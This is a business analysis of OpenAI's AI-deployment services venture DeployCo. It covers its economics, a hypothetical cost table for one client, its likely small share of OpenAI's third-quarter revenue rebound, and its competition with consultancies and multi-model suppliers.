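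It is hard to judge whether 80% is impressive without knowing how well the bank's own analysts do on the same cases. The published account also omits the project's cost and how much time or money the tool saves. BBVA's team might have improved its tool without OpenAI's help, though probably not as quickly.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Launches AI Services Outsourcing Company* describes a second early case, at the farm-machinery maker John Deere. OpenAI helped build a system that gives farmers recommendations during planting, and tested it by reviewing hundreds of real examples with experts. Farmers cut their chemical use by "up to 70%", which is the best result, not the average. This work also came before DeployCo.

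### Why services earn less than software

A software company can sell another copy of a program at very little cost. Selling an AI model's answers costs more, because each one takes computing power, but it doesn't take an employee's time. A consultancy needs roughly twice as many people to double its sales. DeployCo's fees likewise grow roughly in line with its headcount, and it has to pay engineers even when they are between projects.

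*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) describes a race to hire deployment engineers, and Microsoft and Amazon have announced similar programmes. Such competition tends to raise pay, and DeployCo may be unable to pass the full increase on to clients.

OpenAI gains more if a client keeps buying tokens after the engineers leave. Jarvis said that OpenAI's own engineers work in teams of one to five and stay for months or years. The table shows a hypothetical year with one client. Only the 39% margin is a reported figure, from OpenAI's first quarter.

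| One client for one year | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of three engineers at $500,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Fee the client pays for them | $1.0 million |
| Loss on the engineers | $0.5 million |
| Gross margin on the client's use of models | 39% |
| Extra model spending needed to cover the loss | $1.28 million |

The client would have to spend about $1.28 million extra on models that year, because OpenAI keeps 39 cents of each dollar after paying to run them. If OpenAI kept 25 cents, the client would have to spend an extra $2 million. But if the team left after a year and the client used the system for three years in total, about $430,000 a year in extra spending would be enough.

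Whether that is realistic depends on how heavily the client uses AI. $1.28 million would cover about 6,500 employees at the median spending of businesses in Ramp's October sample, but only 133 at the rate of the top tenth. A team could therefore pay for itself by turning one department into very heavy users, but might not if it only got a large company to adopt ChatGPT.

DeployCo pays the engineers, while OpenAI sells the tokens and collects the extra model revenue. The published terms include no agreement to share that revenue. Without one, a job could be very profitable for OpenAI while DeployCo loses money on it, and the outside investors would then depend on the guaranteed return. At a 15% profit margin, DeployCo would need about 4,700 engineers to earn that return from fees alone, even if each brought in a generous $1 million a year.

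Palantir's history suggests that heavy use of forward deployed engineers need not last. Until 2016 the company had more of them than software engineers, according to Orosz (2025) in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*. Its product later took over much of their custom work. Peter McGoohan, a partner at DeployCo's lead investor, TPG, expects the market for AI services to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

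OpenAI has also begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. If DeployCo's clients pay this way, good engineering becomes more valuable to OpenAI, because a badly installed agent would use computing power and earn nothing. OpenAI, not the client, would also take the loss when a project fails.

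### DeployCo's share of the third-quarter rebound

DeployCo almost certainly contributed little to OpenAI's jump in revenue between July and September. It was still choosing its first clients nearly a month into the quarter. Even if 500 engineers had each billed at an annual rate of $1 million for the entire quarter, their fees would have come to $125 million, less than 4% of the $3.3 billion increase.

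Extra model use could not plausibly have made up the difference. For DeployCo to account for half the increase, 167 clients would each have had to spend nearly $10 million more on OpenAI's models in that quarter, during the first weeks of projects that usually take months.

The Information does not mention DeployCo in its summary of the results. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the growth in business revenue to coding tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. Companies can start using all of these without an engineer from OpenAI.

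DeployCo's supporters could fairly reply that one quarter is far too soon to judge it. A customer that signed in August might spend the autumn connecting its data and testing agents on a few cases, and not start paying for heavy use until 2027. That delay is a good reason not to call DeployCo a failure, but it also makes it even less likely that DeployCo caused the rebound.

OpenAI's older engineering programme is more likely to deserve some of the credit. Projects it began in 2025 could have reached full use by the summer, and BBVA's might be one of them. There are no figures for how much revenue such projects bring in. Business spending still fell short of OpenAI's expectations in October and November, despite whatever these projects and DeployCo contributed in the autumn.

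### Partners who compete and clients who mix models

DeployCo depends on consultancies whose business it also threatens. If Capgemini loses a $10 million project to DeployCo, its share of DeployCo's capped profits is unlikely to make up for the loss. The consultancies are all free to recommend Anthropic's models, and one that loses a project to DeployCo could do so with its next client.

OpenAI replies that there is enough work for everyone. It wrote in June that "no single company can deliver every solution, in every market, for every customer", and it is paying partners to take on much of the work. Bain & Company describes its Elite status and its investment in DeployCo as parts of the same ambition. A partner would be expected to say this in a press release, but Bain has put money into both the partnership and DeployCo.

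Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued that AI developers have the technical skill but lack access to boards and senior executives, and cannot advise them in depth on changing their business. OpenAI answered that it often talks to boards about their AI strategy. Vikas Taneja, who manages BCG's partnerships, said the consultancies' strength is helping companies through wider organisational change. If he and Chandrasekaran are right, DeployCo will need the consultancies on its larger projects, which gives both sides a reason to avoid conflict.

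Dependence on one supplier could put off clients as well, because building everything on one company's models exposes them to its outages, price rises and delayed releases. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that DeployCo's engineers connect OpenAI's models to a customer's systems. The recruitment firm Zero G Talent writes that DeployCo will not install Claude or Gemini. OpenAI has not published such a rule, and a recruiter's blog is a weak source for one, but DeployCo has an obvious incentive to install only OpenAI's models.

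Many businesses already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, and other suppliers promote a choice of models as an advantage. *OpenAI Hires Former AWS Partner Sales Leader To Drive AI Channel Growth* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business sells models from both companies and that its partner chief rejects the idea of "one model to rule them all". Ode, Anthropic's venture, will use a rival's model where Claude is unsuitable. An independent consultancy can do the same from the start.

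OpenAI can answer that specialists get more out of a model than generalists do, and that its engineers know what its next model will be able to do. Frontier can also manage agents that run on other suppliers' models, so a client need not give those up. The BBVA case only partly supports the claim about specialists, because the engineer's main idea, having some agents check others, would also work with Claude or Gemini. BBVA could keep the design and switch models, which makes the engineer's help more valuable to the bank but means OpenAI can be less sure of the bank's future spending.
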